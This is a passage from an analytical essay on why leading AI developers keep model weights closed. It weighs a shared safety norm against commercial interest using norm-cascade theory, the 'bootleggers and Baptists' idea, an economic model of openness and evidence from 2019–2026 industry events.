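The GPT-2 precedent was for delay, however, and the delay ended with the release of the full weights. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) recounts that from the next model, GPT-3, onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights closed and their training methods secret. Someone who believes in the norm can say that developers began withholding weights permanently because the models became more dangerous and they became more careful, but the GPT-2 episode did not commit anyone to doing so.

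On June 2, 2022, OpenAI, Cohere and AI21 Labs, which all sold access to language models, announced shared principles. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022) recommends that developers prohibit harmful uses and enforce the prohibition, test for unintended harm, and share what they learn about safety. Anthropic and Google contributed statements of support, so all three of today's leading closed developers publicly endorsed a common idea of responsible conduct.

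But the companies didn't recommend keeping weights closed. They said they had based the principles on their experience with APIs and hoped that others would find them useful "regardless of release strategy", giving open-sourcing as an example. Still, only a company that runs the model can carry out some of the measures, such as limiting how many requests a customer makes, approving applications in advance or watching for unusual activity. A developer that tried to follow the whole list would therefore find it hard to publish its weights.

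On July 21, 2023, the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies, which Ee and O’Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, list as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and Inflection. According to the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the companies promised to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights". They would restrict access to employees who needed it, store the weights securely and set up programmes to detect insider threats. The promise applied to models more powerful than GPT-4, Claude 2 and any others then available.

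In the 2023 commitments, the companies promised to guard unreleased model weights against theft and leaks. The danger was real, since the weights of Meta's first Llama model had leaked that March. But the promise doesn't prevent a company from publishing its own weights, and Meta went on publishing Llama models after signing. The wording is also commercial. The companies agreed to treat unreleased weights as "core intellectual property for their business" and to protect them as they would their most valuable trade secrets. The signatories did not agree to a rule against open weights, so the commitments are not proof of one.

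### How far the norm has spread

*International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (Finnemore and Sikkink, 1998) offers a way to judge how established a norm is. It finds that successful norms among states, such as women's suffrage and the laws of war, tend to pass through three stages. In the first, emergence, committed people called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade others that some behaviour is right or wrong. If a critical mass accepts the idea, a cascade follows, in which the rest join quickly because they want to win approval, belong, or think well of themselves. In the last stage, internalisation, people take the norm for granted and stop debating it.

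Adoption of a norm can speed up sharply. Twenty countries adopted women's suffrage between the Seneca Falls Convention of 1848 and 1930, and about forty-eight more did so in the next twenty years. Finnemore and Sikkink suggest that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of states have accepted the norm. It also matters which states accept it, because some are critical, meaning that the norm can't achieve its purpose without them. A ban on land mines, for example, gains little from the support of a country that never made or used them.

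The first stage of Finnemore and Sikkink's model fits the history of closed weights well. In 2019, OpenAI's policy staff acted as norm entrepreneurs. They named the problem, set an example and joined discussions organised by the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group that served as what Finnemore and Sikkink call an organisational platform. Staff also took the idea to a rival company. Amodei and Clark co-wrote the GPT-2 announcement and later helped found Anthropic. Finnemore and Sikkink think professions are powerful in spreading norms because training teaches people what to value as well as what to do. Two rival laboratories with staff from the same small circle could easily share a view of responsible publication without a signed agreement.

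"International Norm Dynamics and Political Change" gives the case its best support. It recommends identifying norms by looking for justifications, since people rarely explain themselves when nobody expects them to act otherwise. For example, the United States explained why it kept land mines in Korea, which suggests that it recognised the emerging norm against them. In 2019 OpenAI had to explain why it was withholding weights, but by 2025 it was explaining, with pages of test results, why it was safe to publish some. For OpenAI at least, the decision that needed justifying had changed from withholding weights to publishing them.

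A 2024 essay from Chatham House, the British policy institute, complained that access through an API was becoming the standard across the industry, and that the most common narrative equated closed AI with responsible AI. A critic of that narrative has no motive to exaggerate how respectable closed weights had become. If the essay is right, people had begun to attach a moral judgement to withholding weights, which distinguishes a norm from a habit.

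But the cascade hasn't happened. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu can build models near the frontier, and all three publish weights. They are critical in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense, more so than most states were for the land mine treaty. Each country that gave up land mines left fewer in the ground, even if others refused. With weights, one capable developer that publishes a dangerous model can give everyone access to it, even if every other developer withholds its weights. A norm against publishing such models therefore works only if nearly every capable developer follows it.

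Observers looking for a settled norm also repeatedly failed to find one. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, said that norms for developing and deploying such models responsibly were not yet well established. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023), which applies Finnemore and Sikkink's three stages to the use of language models for propaganda, mentions an open letter by AI researchers about GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an extremist-friendly message board. The researchers said they were speaking out because the field lacked community norms. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found no commonly adopted industry standard for when to release advanced weights, and noted that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

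The evidence therefore fits the first stage, emergence. None of the three closed companies has published the weights of a flagship model in years, which could mean they have internalised the practice, but firms that each gain from secrecy would behave the same way. Amodei also has to defend his views on the practice in public, so it is still open to debate. The older norm of openness in AI research still has many supporters, and Finnemore and Sikkink would expect it to compete with the new one.

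A less demanding norm than withholding weights may have spread further. Tse and colleagues accept that developers should test models for dangerous abilities before publishing them, and should set stricter thresholds for open weights than for closed ones, because developers can do little once open weights are released. A Chinese open-weight developer helped write the paper, which suggests that the norm of testing first has spread even to developers that publish their weights.

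The best evidence of a more specific shared rule comes from Brooks. In August 2025 he wrote that companies were converging on an "unspoken consensus" to open models behind the frontier and close those at it. OpenAI had just released gpt-oss as an open model, two days before releasing the stronger GPT-5 as a closed one. Meta, long the most prominent American advocate of open weights, had delayed its largest open model and was citing "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable ones. The two companies had started from opposite positions and arrived at nearly the same policy. Brooks thinks the policy is a mistake, for the same reasons he opposes precaution in general, but he doesn't think the companies' choices are purely commercial.

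His description fits OpenAI and Google better than Anthropic, which has opened nothing, and it doesn't fit Moonshot, which publishes its best work. It is also his interpretation of what the companies did and said. OpenAI and Anthropic say publishing some weights could be dangerous. In their statements from 2018 to 2026, neither says it keeps its weights closed because the other does or expects it to. Brooks and Chatham House make that claim, and both wish the pattern would end.

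## The case for commercial interest

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each sell access to models that cost a great deal to train, and each would lose sales if customers could get the same models elsewhere for less. If this commercial interest is reason enough for each company to keep its weights private, the practice can be explained without assuming that the companies expect anything of one another, as they would under a shared norm.

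The timing is consistent with a commercial motive. GPT-3 was the first model whose weights OpenAI never published, and also the first it sold. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* notes that some industry observers made this connection, since secrecy began at about the time models became economically useful. But a model useful enough to sell is probably also more useful to a criminal, so the timing is consistent with the safety explanation too.

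### What publishing would cost a seller

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer spends $1 billion training a model, then charges $10 for work that costs it $2 in chips and electricity. The other $8 helps recover the training cost and fund the next model. If the developer publishes the weights, any company with enough chips can run the same model and charge $3. That company still makes a profit because it never paid for the training. Other hosts then undercut it until the price is close to the $2 cost of running the model.

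According to Taboga (2026), in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1*, the cost of renting chips capped the price of R1, a Chinese open-weight model that alarmed investors in January 2025. Anyone could host R1, so no single seller could set its price. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens, while OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, a closed model that, like R1, reasoned through problems step by step. Openness accounts for only part of that difference, because DeepSeek had also designed R1 to be cheap to run. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* cites two papers that compared models more broadly and found that open-weight models cost customers 70–90% less to use than equally capable closed ones.

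Open models also hold down closed companies' prices even when nobody switches. *Token Economics for LLM Agents* (2026) explains that a good open model lets customers credibly threaten to leave, which limits what a closed provider can charge for a given level of quality. At present, customers can only threaten to leave for another company's open model, which is usually a few months behind. If OpenAI published the weights of GPT-6.2 Astra, its customers could threaten to get the same model elsewhere.

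Published weights would also make it easier for customers to leave. A business that drops a closed model has to switch to a different one, rewrite its instructions, test everything again and find out what the new model gets wrong. With published weights, it can change hosts and keep the model. *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter from July, lists this among the benefits of open weights because organisations don't want to be "locked into a single provider". Amodei declined to sign the letter, but he agreed in his statement for Anthropic that open weights give customers more control and, for some uses at least, strengthen competition. Those benefits to customers are bad for Anthropic's sales.

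Customers were already complaining about cost before Moonshot released Kimi K3. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), Matt Rogers, the chief executive of Mill, calls the risk of businesses switching to cheaper models "existential" and says some open models are as good "without the price tag".

Releasing weights would also help competitors. According to Fortune (2025), most leading laboratories keep their models private because rivals could otherwise copy the core technology, fine-tune it, or turn it into a commodity. The weights don't reveal how a developer trained a model, but they do reveal its design, and a competitor can continue training from them. This may be why Anthropic still withholds the weights of its oldest Claude models, which is hard to explain on safety grounds. Few people would pay for those models today, but a competitor might still learn something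 from their weights about how Anthropic builds its current ones.

The three companies spend enormous sums before they earn anything back, so they also need investors who believe that future customers will pay. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 before selling shares to the public. Anthropic had raised $141 billion and committed itself to roughly $800 billion of computing, and its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion. Investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). A buyer at that price is paying for many years of sales, which would be much harder to count on if anyone could download the product.

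In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) argues that OpenAI and Anthropic oppose open models because of this problem. Artzi thinks the companies' apps and servers alone could hardly justify such valuations. Artzi is a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, and deliberately leaves Google out of the discussion.

Share prices offer some support for the commercial explanation. Taboga found that shares in Zhipu fell by 35.1% and those in MiniMax, another Chinese AI developer, by 17.1% in the days around Kimi K3's launch in July 2026. Alibaba and Tencent, which build models but also have other large businesses, fell by 0.7% and 1.3%. Futures that track the value of OpenAI and Anthropic fell by 5.0% and 1.8%. Taboga interprets this pattern as a sign that investors worried most about companies with little to sell except a model. However, a war, an earnings season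 and a wider fall in chip shares also moved prices that week, and the futures trade thinly on cryptocurrency exchanges. Moonshot had promised K3's weights but hadn't yet published them, so investors may have been reacting more to a strong new competitor than to openness.

A closed company wouldn't lose all its revenue by publishing its weights. Taboga points out that customers usually buy a whole service, with reliable servers, contracts, support and links to software they already use. In the eighteen months after R1 came out, use of open models rose sharply, but use of closed models grew too. Axios reports that businesses kept paying Anthropic's premium prices despite the backlash over cost. So L, the revenue lost by publishing, is smaller than it first appears. But the commercial explanation only requires L to be larger than G, the gain from release. It is hard to think of a gain that would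 offset even a modest fall in the price of nearly everything Anthropic sells.

### The leak that closed weights can't stop

Distillation requires only a model's answers, which a company that sells access has to provide. A competitor can open accounts, send a very large number of questions and train its own model to produce similar answers. If it then publishes the weights, other hosts can offer that model at close to the cost of hardware. The original developer ends up competing with a cheap approximation of its model, even though it never released its own weights.

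Amodei's statement says distillation takes much less computing than training a model from scratch. He thinks it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier, but not level with it. If so, Artzi observes, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp". Artzi also notes that some people doubt the recent accusations, because the timeline doesn't fit or distillation may not work that well.

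Distillation makes closed weights less valuable, but a company with Anthropic's quarterly revenue still gains a lot from a few months in which nobody else can sell an equally good model. Publishing the weights would also make distillation easier. A competitor would no longer need to pay for each answer or use false accounts, and it could record the probability the model gives to every possible next token, which is much more useful for training than the text alone.

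If companies withhold their weights for commercial reasons, they should resist distillation just as hard, and Anthropic does. It has accused Chinese laboratories of "industrial-scale" campaigns and wants the government to deter them. Amodei's reason is national security, since distillation partly makes up for the advanced chips that China can't buy. Deterring it would protect Anthropic's revenue equally well. Axios reports that critics see distillation as routine in the industry and find the complaint awkward coming from a company that paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, though it quotes no one who thinks the accusations are invented.

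OpenAI and Google signed the July letter, which defends distillation as a widely used technique. But the letter makes an exception for "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" and proposes legal and commercial remedies for them. A company could therefore sign it and still pursue anyone who copied its flagship model.

### When would a profit-seeking developer be open?

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, treat openness purely as a business decision. Their economic model (revised in November 2026) has two periods and three companies. An incumbent developer is the only supplier in the first period. A deployer sells users an application built on the incumbent's AI model, much as Cursor builds a programming tool on models from several developers. In the second period, an entrant offers a competing model at a low price, and the deployer decides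 whether to switch.

The incumbent first chooses a fee, either high or low, and a level of openness, η. Openness combines access to the weights and the model's design with documentation, tools, stable interfaces and licence terms, so a developer could raise η just by writing better manuals.

Openness makes the incumbent's model cheaper for the deployer to adapt, so the deployer builds a better application, people use it more, and the incumbent collects more fees. But some of what the incumbent discloses will also help the deployer adapt the entrant's model later. Experience, by contrast, gives the deployer a reason to stay with the incumbent. Its staff learn how the incumbent's model behaves and where it fails, and in the basic version of the economic model, none of this knowledge carries over to a competitor's product.

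In the second period the two developers end up offering the same fee and the same openness, so only these two effects are left to compare. The cost of adapting the incumbent's model is divided by 1 + kQ, where Q is how much the deployer used it in the first period and k is how much each unit of use taught the deployer. The cost of adapting the entrant's model is divided by 1 + η. The deployer therefore stays if

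kQ ≥ η

In words, it stays if its experience with this particular model is worth at least as much as the help it gets from the incumbent's disclosures when it moves to another. The incumbent has three strategies worth considering:

| Strategy | First-period fee | Openness | The deployer in the second period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | High | Full | Switches to the entrant |
| Defend | High | Low enough to keep the deployer | Stays |
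| Dominate | Low | Low enough to keep the deployer, but higher than in Defend | Stays |

Under Harvest, the incumbent expects to lose the deployer anyway, so it has no reason to withhold anything. Under Dominate, the low fee encourages so much use and learning that the deployer stays even though the incumbent discloses more.

The best strategy depends on k. Xu and colleagues illustrate their result with an example in which a deployer earns 5 per unit of use, the possible fees are 2.5 and 0.5, the adaptation-cost factor is 1 and the maximum openness is 1.5. Putting those values into their formulas gives the incumbent the following total profits.

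| k | Harvest | Defend | Dominate | Openness under the best strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | **7.81** | 6.79 | 5.08 | 1.50 |
| 0.21 | 7.81 | **8.05** | 7.46 | 0.36 |
| 0.25 | 7.81 | 8.64 | **9.00** | 1.29 |

As the deployer's learning grows stronger, the incumbent's openness falls and then rises. When the deployer learns little, the incumbent could keep it only by disclosing almost nothing, which would cost too much in current fees. So the incumbent opens fully, charges the high fee and lets the deployer go. With somewhat stronger learning, the deployer's future fees become worth protecting, and the incumbent suddenly becomes much less open. When learning is stronger still, the deployer is so used to the incumbent's model that the incumbent can disclose more and still keep the deployer.

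These equations leave out harm to anyone outside the market. Xu and colleagues count the companies' profits and the users' benefit, and say that a full assessment of policy would have to add safety. The middle row of the table therefore supports the commercial view, because it shows a company restricting openness without considering hackers or pandemics. It doesn't show that real companies decide this way, and Xu and colleagues warn that outsiders can't tell which strategy a company is following from its prices and disclosures alone.

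The top row, however, describes a company that opens fully because it wants money, so a profit motive doesn't by itself predict closed weights. This result may not carry over to OpenAI, because Xu and colleagues' model leaves out competing hosts that charge less. In the model, the incumbent keeps collecting its fee however much it discloses. Xu and colleagues have in mind companies such as Alibaba, which publishes its Qwen models and also charges to run them on its cloud. If other hosts could take the weights and undercut the incumbent in the first period, Harvest would be less profitable. The model also assumes that the two developers' AI models are about equally capable, whereas a company at the frontier has a lead to protect.

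### Who closes and who opens

If the commercial view is right, companies that sell access to models will keep their weights closed, and companies that sell complements will publish theirs. People buy more of a product's complements when the product gets cheaper, as with printers and ink. For AI models, complements include chips, cloud computing and advertising space in apps that use AI.

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, gave the clearest company statement of the commercial case in a 2024 letter defending the release of Llama. Fortune quotes him as writing that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", and he added that releasing models would do so for closed providers. *Openness in AI and downstream governance* (2025) draws the same contrast between a company like OpenAI, for which the leading model is the business goal, and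 Meta, for which a model can be a tool for reaching other goals.

Many of the companies that signed the July letter fit the prediction. Nvidia, AMD and Intel sell chips, Microsoft and Amazon rent out computers, and Hugging Face depends on people sharing models. Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, doubts that any of the leading voices spoke from principle alone. Nvidia sells more chips when more people run models themselves, and Replit, which builds on other developers' models, would welcome some downward pressure on prices. Artzi adds that Nvidia does better with many small developers than with a few large ones that can afford to design their own chips. Alibaba also fits, because some of the people who publish modified versions of its Qwen models will rent its computers. Xu and colleagues cite Hugging Face's count of more than 150,000 such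 versions.

OpenAI and Google also signed, although both sell access. Their signatures are weak evidence against the prediction, because the signatories asked the government not to restrict open weights but didn't commit to publishing any. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may really be worried about officials deciding which models companies can offer. Axios says Anthropic, the only leading laboratory that refused to sign, was left alone to defend "the business model all three companies still depend on".

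Google is harder to explain. It sells advertising, cloud computing and its own AI chips, so it has the same kind of reason to publish model weights as Meta, Amazon and Nvidia. It publishes the weights of its small Gemma models but keeps Gemini closed. A defender of the commercial view can answer that Google also sells access to Gemini and wouldn't want to give a rival search engine the model behind its own. That may well be right, but it relies on knowledge of Google's business. A simple division between companies that sell access to models and companies that sell complements would have wrongly placed Google among those that publish. Meta doesn't fit this division neatly either. It kept the weights of Muse Spark private in April 2026, then announced in August that it would open a later version (Fortune, 2026).

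Moonshot looks like the clearest exception, because it sells subscriptions and API access but still publishes its best weights. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, argued in July 2026 that Chinese developers publish their weights partly because few people would pay for a model that is behind the frontier. If he is right, they lose little revenue by publishing, and they gain users and attention. But Ball is not a neutral observer. According to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*, he also warned that month that a world dominated by open weights could lead to "full AI communism".

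His explanation suits a model with little demand, but Kimi K3 was in high demand. Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens, half the price of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol but more than three times that of GLM-5.2. Three days after the launch, it stopped accepting new subscriptions because it didn't have enough computing power to meet demand. The promised weights may have attracted some customers, but they were clearly willing to pay for a model that was slightly behind.

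Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, offers Scientific American a better explanation for this case. American export controls have left Chinese laboratories short of chips. If Moonshot publishes K3's weights, other companies can run the model on chips they have already bought, and it spreads much further than Moonshot could take it alone. Moonshot can still sell access, and because it is turning customers away, it loses little when other companies serve them.

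Both explanations are commercial, and a theory that attributes both closed and open weights to the profit motive risks fitting any outcome. But Ball's and Chan's accounts imply a testable prediction that a Chinese developer would start withholding its best weights if it reached the frontier and had all the chips it needed.

### A forecast from 2022

In 2022, a researcher who had studied how developers published nine models similar to GPT-3 gave a 70% chance that the three leading developers would be more closed in each following year than they were in 2022. These were then Google, DeepMind (still a separate laboratory) and OpenAI. The expected reasons included keeping a technical lead and protecting intellectual property.

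The forecast was right about the strongest models. None of the leading three companies has published the weights of a flagship since. This was a safe prediction, because OpenAI had already withheld the weights of GPT-3 and Google had withheld those of PaLM, its largest language model. Companies still had more technical detail to withhold. In 2022 even the leading laboratories usually published how they had designed and trained a model, but the following year OpenAI's report on GPT-4 left out even its size. Companies did release the weights of some smaller models, including Google's Gemma family from 2024 and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 2025.

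The researcher also expected, with 70% confidence, that some developer would stay within a year of the best models and deliberately spread what it had. Meta, DeepSeek and Moonshot have all done this. The researcher's big mistake was assuming that the front-runners would stay more than two years ahead of everyone else, when the lead is now a few months.

The forecast did reasonably well, but it only weakly supports the commercial view. It also listed fear of misuse and a wish to avoid regulators' attention as reasons for secrecy. A developer worried only about harm would also have become more closed over those years as its models became more capable.

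### Can a profitable policy be sincere?

Most people hold some beliefs through their work that also benefit them financially. A dentist who recommends two check-ups a year earns more when patients follow the advice, but usually believes it. Amodei says protecting American AI companies from competition "has never been my goal", and he isn't necessarily lying just because closed weights suit Anthropic. Artzi, who harshly criticizes the self-interest on every side of this debate, still calls the safety reasons "not invalid".

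Anthropic warns investors as well as the public about the danger. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*, reports that the company's prospectus warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people within the company share the concern. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so a warning there is weak evidence of sincere concern. But few companies selling shares warn of human extinction. Someone who believes the warning has a reason to keep the weights private regardless of the effect on revenue.

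Anthropic's legal form is also compatible with a sincere motive. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that, as a public benefit corporation, the company must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people it affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI. Directors can therefore give up some profit for safety without breaching their duty to stockholders, though this doesn't show how often they have done so. Mowshowitz thinks the prospectus plays down both the danger and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, presumably because it is addressed to prospective shareholders.

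The three companies have a commercial motive to withhold weights, and they plainly have the opportunity. That does not prove they withhold them for commercial reasons, particularly when another motive would lead to the same decision. The commercial view still needs evidence from a time when the two motives favored different decisions. OpenAI's internal messages might supply some. The strongest evidence would be that a company judged a model too dangerous to publish, then published it for money while the danger was unchanged.

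## The case that both are at work

Companies may withhold model weights both because they believe release would be dangerous and because withholding is profitable. These motives could be related in several ways. Each company might have weighed the danger separately and reached the same conclusion. People who believe in the policy and people who profit from it might be sustaining it together. Or the profit might have shaped the belief. All three explanations are consistent with what the companies do now, but they lead to different predictions about what the companies would do if withholding weights stopped making money.

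### Separate judgements, same answer

Even without a shared norm, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind might each have estimated what attackers could do with their best model and decided not to publish its weights.

Companies that judge for themselves will probably draw the line in different places, as these companies do. OpenAI and Google publish the weights of some of their weaker models, while Anthropic publishes none. Amodei also wants to use tests to determine how risky open weights are, which fits this account. In his July statement for Anthropic, he said that testing would have to be global to work and that even the Chinese government would need to take part, so he isn't relying on a norm among a few American laboratories.

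Private judgement doesn't explain why Anthropic still withholds its oldest Claude models. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) describes another case that fits this explanation poorly, in which Anthropic abandoned a safety guarantee for new model releases, saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. The guarantee wasn't about weights, but a company that followed only its own judgement would seem to have little reason to watch its rivals. However, rivals' releases change the marginal risk of a company's own release, so even an honest estimate of harm has to take them into account.

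The companies' agreement that weights should be withheld is also less convincing because they all have a commercial interest in withholding them.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), the economist Bruce Yandle tried to explain why businesses sometimes defend costly regulations. He had joined the federal government hoping to teach regulators some economics, but found that many of them already knew it and that some industry representatives were afraid he would get rid of the rules.

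Yandle's example was the laws that closed bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists lobbied for these laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, liked them because they had no legal competition one day a week. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to support the law, and the bootleggers had money to help keep it in place. Sixteen years later, in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, Yandle argued that neither moral appeals nor campaign contributions are enough alone.

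Writing for the Cato Institute, Jeremy Horpedahl described an almost literal case. Counties in Arkansas can vote on whether to allow alcohol sales, but only after 38% of registered voters sign a petition. In 2008 campaigners tried to legalise sales in Sharp County. One opposing committee raised about $18,000, nearly all of it from churches. Another raised about $56,000 from liquor stores in nearby counties and distributors in Missouri. The two committees spent almost everything on legal fees, and the courts rejected enough signatures to keep the question off the ballot. The liquor stores stayed out of a second campaign four years later. The churches raised about $11,000, spent most of it on advertising, and lost.

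The money may have mattered less than this suggests. The churches chose a poor strategy in 2012, and Horpedahl doesn't know why the stores stayed out. They may have done so partly because they expected to lose. But the pattern extends beyond one county. Of eleven counties that legalised sales in the years up to 2020, only one had a large liquor-store campaign against legalisation. The other side in that county got most of its money from Walmart and spent more than four times as much. The church group in Sharp County said it would never have taken alcohol money, and Horpedahl sees no reason to doubt this. Churches and liquor stores could help each other without making a deal or even liking each other.

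Yandle was writing about laws, and no law requires OpenAI to keep its weights closed, but a similar alliance could exist inside a company. Safety researchers would supply the reason that executives give in public, while the sales department and investors would keep anyone from seriously proposing to release the weights. This alliance would be less durable than one behind a law, because a board can change a release policy quickly.

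It could also break up for a reason Yandle described. New technology or changed costs can turn a protective rule into a burden on the firms it protected. AT&T had a monopoly on American telephone service, but the rules that came with it kept the company out of newer businesses its own inventions had helped create. Once those businesses offered better prospects than telephones, the monopoly was worth less to AT&T. Closed weights could lose their value to an AI company in the same way.

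### The charge against AI companies

People who apply the theory to AI mostly have regulation in mind. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen did so in 2023, saying that big companies wanted "a government-protected cartel" that would shield them from start-ups and open-source AI (Confino, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*). His firm declined to say which companies he meant. Andreessen had his own interest, since he sat on the board of Meta, which was then publishing its models' weights.

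Yandle took up the subject himself in 2024, in *AI's Cozy Crony Capitalism*, published in Reason. The year before, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency that would license powerful AI systems. Yandle thought the appeal "may well be altruistic", but pointed out that OpenAI could profit from helping to write standards that everyone else would have to meet. Altman might therefore be both the believer and the beneficiary, who are different people in the Sunday closing story.

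David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI adviser, accuses Amodei of regulatory capture, which means shaping rules to protect established firms from competitors. In August 2026 Amodei replied that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down the leading companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Kahn (2026) reports in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’* that Amodei noted that many of the rules Anthropic has supported exempt companies with low revenue or low spending on training, or cover only the most advanced models.

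This is a better answer than his earlier one, that protecting American companies from competition had never been his goal, because the theory doesn't depend on anyone's goals. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and applies Yandle's idea to AI at length, accepts that such alliances "need not be cynical" but says the results are the same. Yandle says bootleggers can be recognised by the details of the rules they support. They would back a ban on selling liquor on Sundays but not one on drinking it, because they "want to limit competition, not intake". He also cites the Clean Air Act of 1977, which delighted producers of dirty coal by requiring expensive scrubbers at every new coal-fired power plant, even those that burned clean coal.

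A ban on all capable open-weight models, dangerous or not, would resemble the scrubber rule. Amodei opposes such a ban, and the testing he wants would apply to Anthropic's closed models too. But the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* (2026), an opinion piece, argues that only rich companies could afford the tests. The exemptions address this objection for a ten-person start-up, but not for a developer like Moonshot, which gives away models near the frontier. Masnick (2026) adds in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* that the company "just wants to ban everything that makes them good".

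### When interest shapes belief

Andy Konwinski, a founder of the software company Databricks, wants a publicly supported research centre that would keep advanced AI open. He shares the fear of cyberattacks and biological weapons, and describes many leaders of the closed laboratories as thoughtful people. But in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he calls the instinct to centralise access one of the "least examined assumptions" in the debate, and thinks incentives are moving the industry towards concentration without anyone planning it. He offers no evidence about what those leaders would believe if they were paid differently.

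*Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining* (Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues, 1995) describes an experiment in which pairs of students read the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident and negotiated a settlement, one as the plaintiff and one as the defendant. When the students knew their side before reading the file, 28% of the pairs failed to agree, compared with 6% when they found out afterwards. All the students read the same facts, but the views of those who already had a side to defend ended up further apart.

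The order of events matters for AI companies too. Amodei and Clark helped make the case for withholding GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI had no product to protect, so they formed their view before they had much commercial interest in it. An engineer who joins Anthropic today may own shares in the company, and will read new studies of open weights with that in mind. Money is therefore a poor explanation of how the founders came to their view, but a better one of why their companies might be slow to revise it.

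The experiment is good evidence that a personal stake can affect how people interpret ambiguous facts, and the facts about open weights are ambiguous. It is much weaker evidence about the size of the effect in an AI lab, where researchers argue over the same question for years and some could find well-paid work elsewhere. Some employees also hold views that seem to go against their interests. Axios reported that Anthropic and more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and other companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking the American government to help develop tools to "deliberately pace" frontier AI. Slower progress could cost their employers a lot of money, though a company that is already ahead might lose less.

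Commercial interest can also determine which beliefs survive without changing anyone's mind. The economist Alchian illustrated this in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (1950). Thousands of travellers leave Chicago by roads picked at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An observer further along meets only the people who took that road, and may credit them with foresight. Founders of AI companies may likewise have started with varied opinions about openness. Training a frontier model now costs billions of dollars, as Konwinski notes, and a founder who thought closed weights were safer could raise that money by selling access. Founders who thought everyone should have the weights found it harder to raise, unless they had another source of income.

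Selection may well be part of the explanation, but there is little evidence for it. A proper test would follow many start-ups with different views on openness and see which survived, and there have been too few frontier laboratories for that. Moonshot and DeepSeek have also survived while publishing their best models. At most, selection explains why the surviving companies that depend on selling access tend to be run by people comfortable with closed weights.

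### If closure stopped paying

Cheaper open models could eventually make closed weights unprofitable. In the September 2026 edition of Mozilla's report, one open model scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index of ability and cost 30% as much.

Suppose a company could now earn more by publishing its flagship model and selling something else, while the model is as dangerous as before and its main rivals still withhold theirs. Only the financial term in the release inequality has changed.

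| Account | What the company would do |
|---|---|
| Commercial interest alone | Publish once it is confident of the profit |
| Shared norm | Withhold for as long as enough rivals do |
| Private judgement | Withhold until its estimate of the harm falls, whatever rivals do |
| Bootleggers and Baptists | Publish after an internal fight, which the believers lose |
| Interest shapes belief | Come to think, sincerely, that the danger was smaller than it had feared, then publish |

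An account that combines both motives is useful only if it rules something out. A critic might complain that such a mixture can explain anything, since one can credit the Baptists' moral motive when a company withholds its weights and the bootleggers' commercial motive when it publishes them. Yandle invites this complaint when he writes that, once you know the theory, bootleggers and Baptists "are everywhere".

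The private judgement explanation would be weakened if a company published a model's weights for money while its own tests still showed serious danger, or if it kept refusing a profitable release of a model it had found harmless. Anthropic's withholding of its old models comes close to the second case, but Anthropic may not expect to gain by publishing them.

If a company kept its flagship model closed for years after the policy had clearly become a financial loss, that would be strong evidence against the bootleggers-and-Baptists account, because belief alone would explain the decision. Commercial interest alone may also be enough, since ordinary software companies have kept their source code secret for decades without making a moral case for it. A law needs a public reason because it needs votes, but a company can keep a trade secret without one. The believers may therefore affect how AI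 companies explain closed weights more than whether they keep them closed.

The idea that interest shapes belief is the hardest to refute, because a sincere change of mind looks the same from outside whether evidence or money caused it. But if it is right, estimates of danger should follow income. It would look wrong if a company began to profit from openness and its safety staff kept giving the same private estimates for years, or if employees who had left and sold their shares stayed just as worried. It would gain support if the company lowered its estimate soon after its business changed, with no new tests to explain why.

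## Reasons given in public and in private

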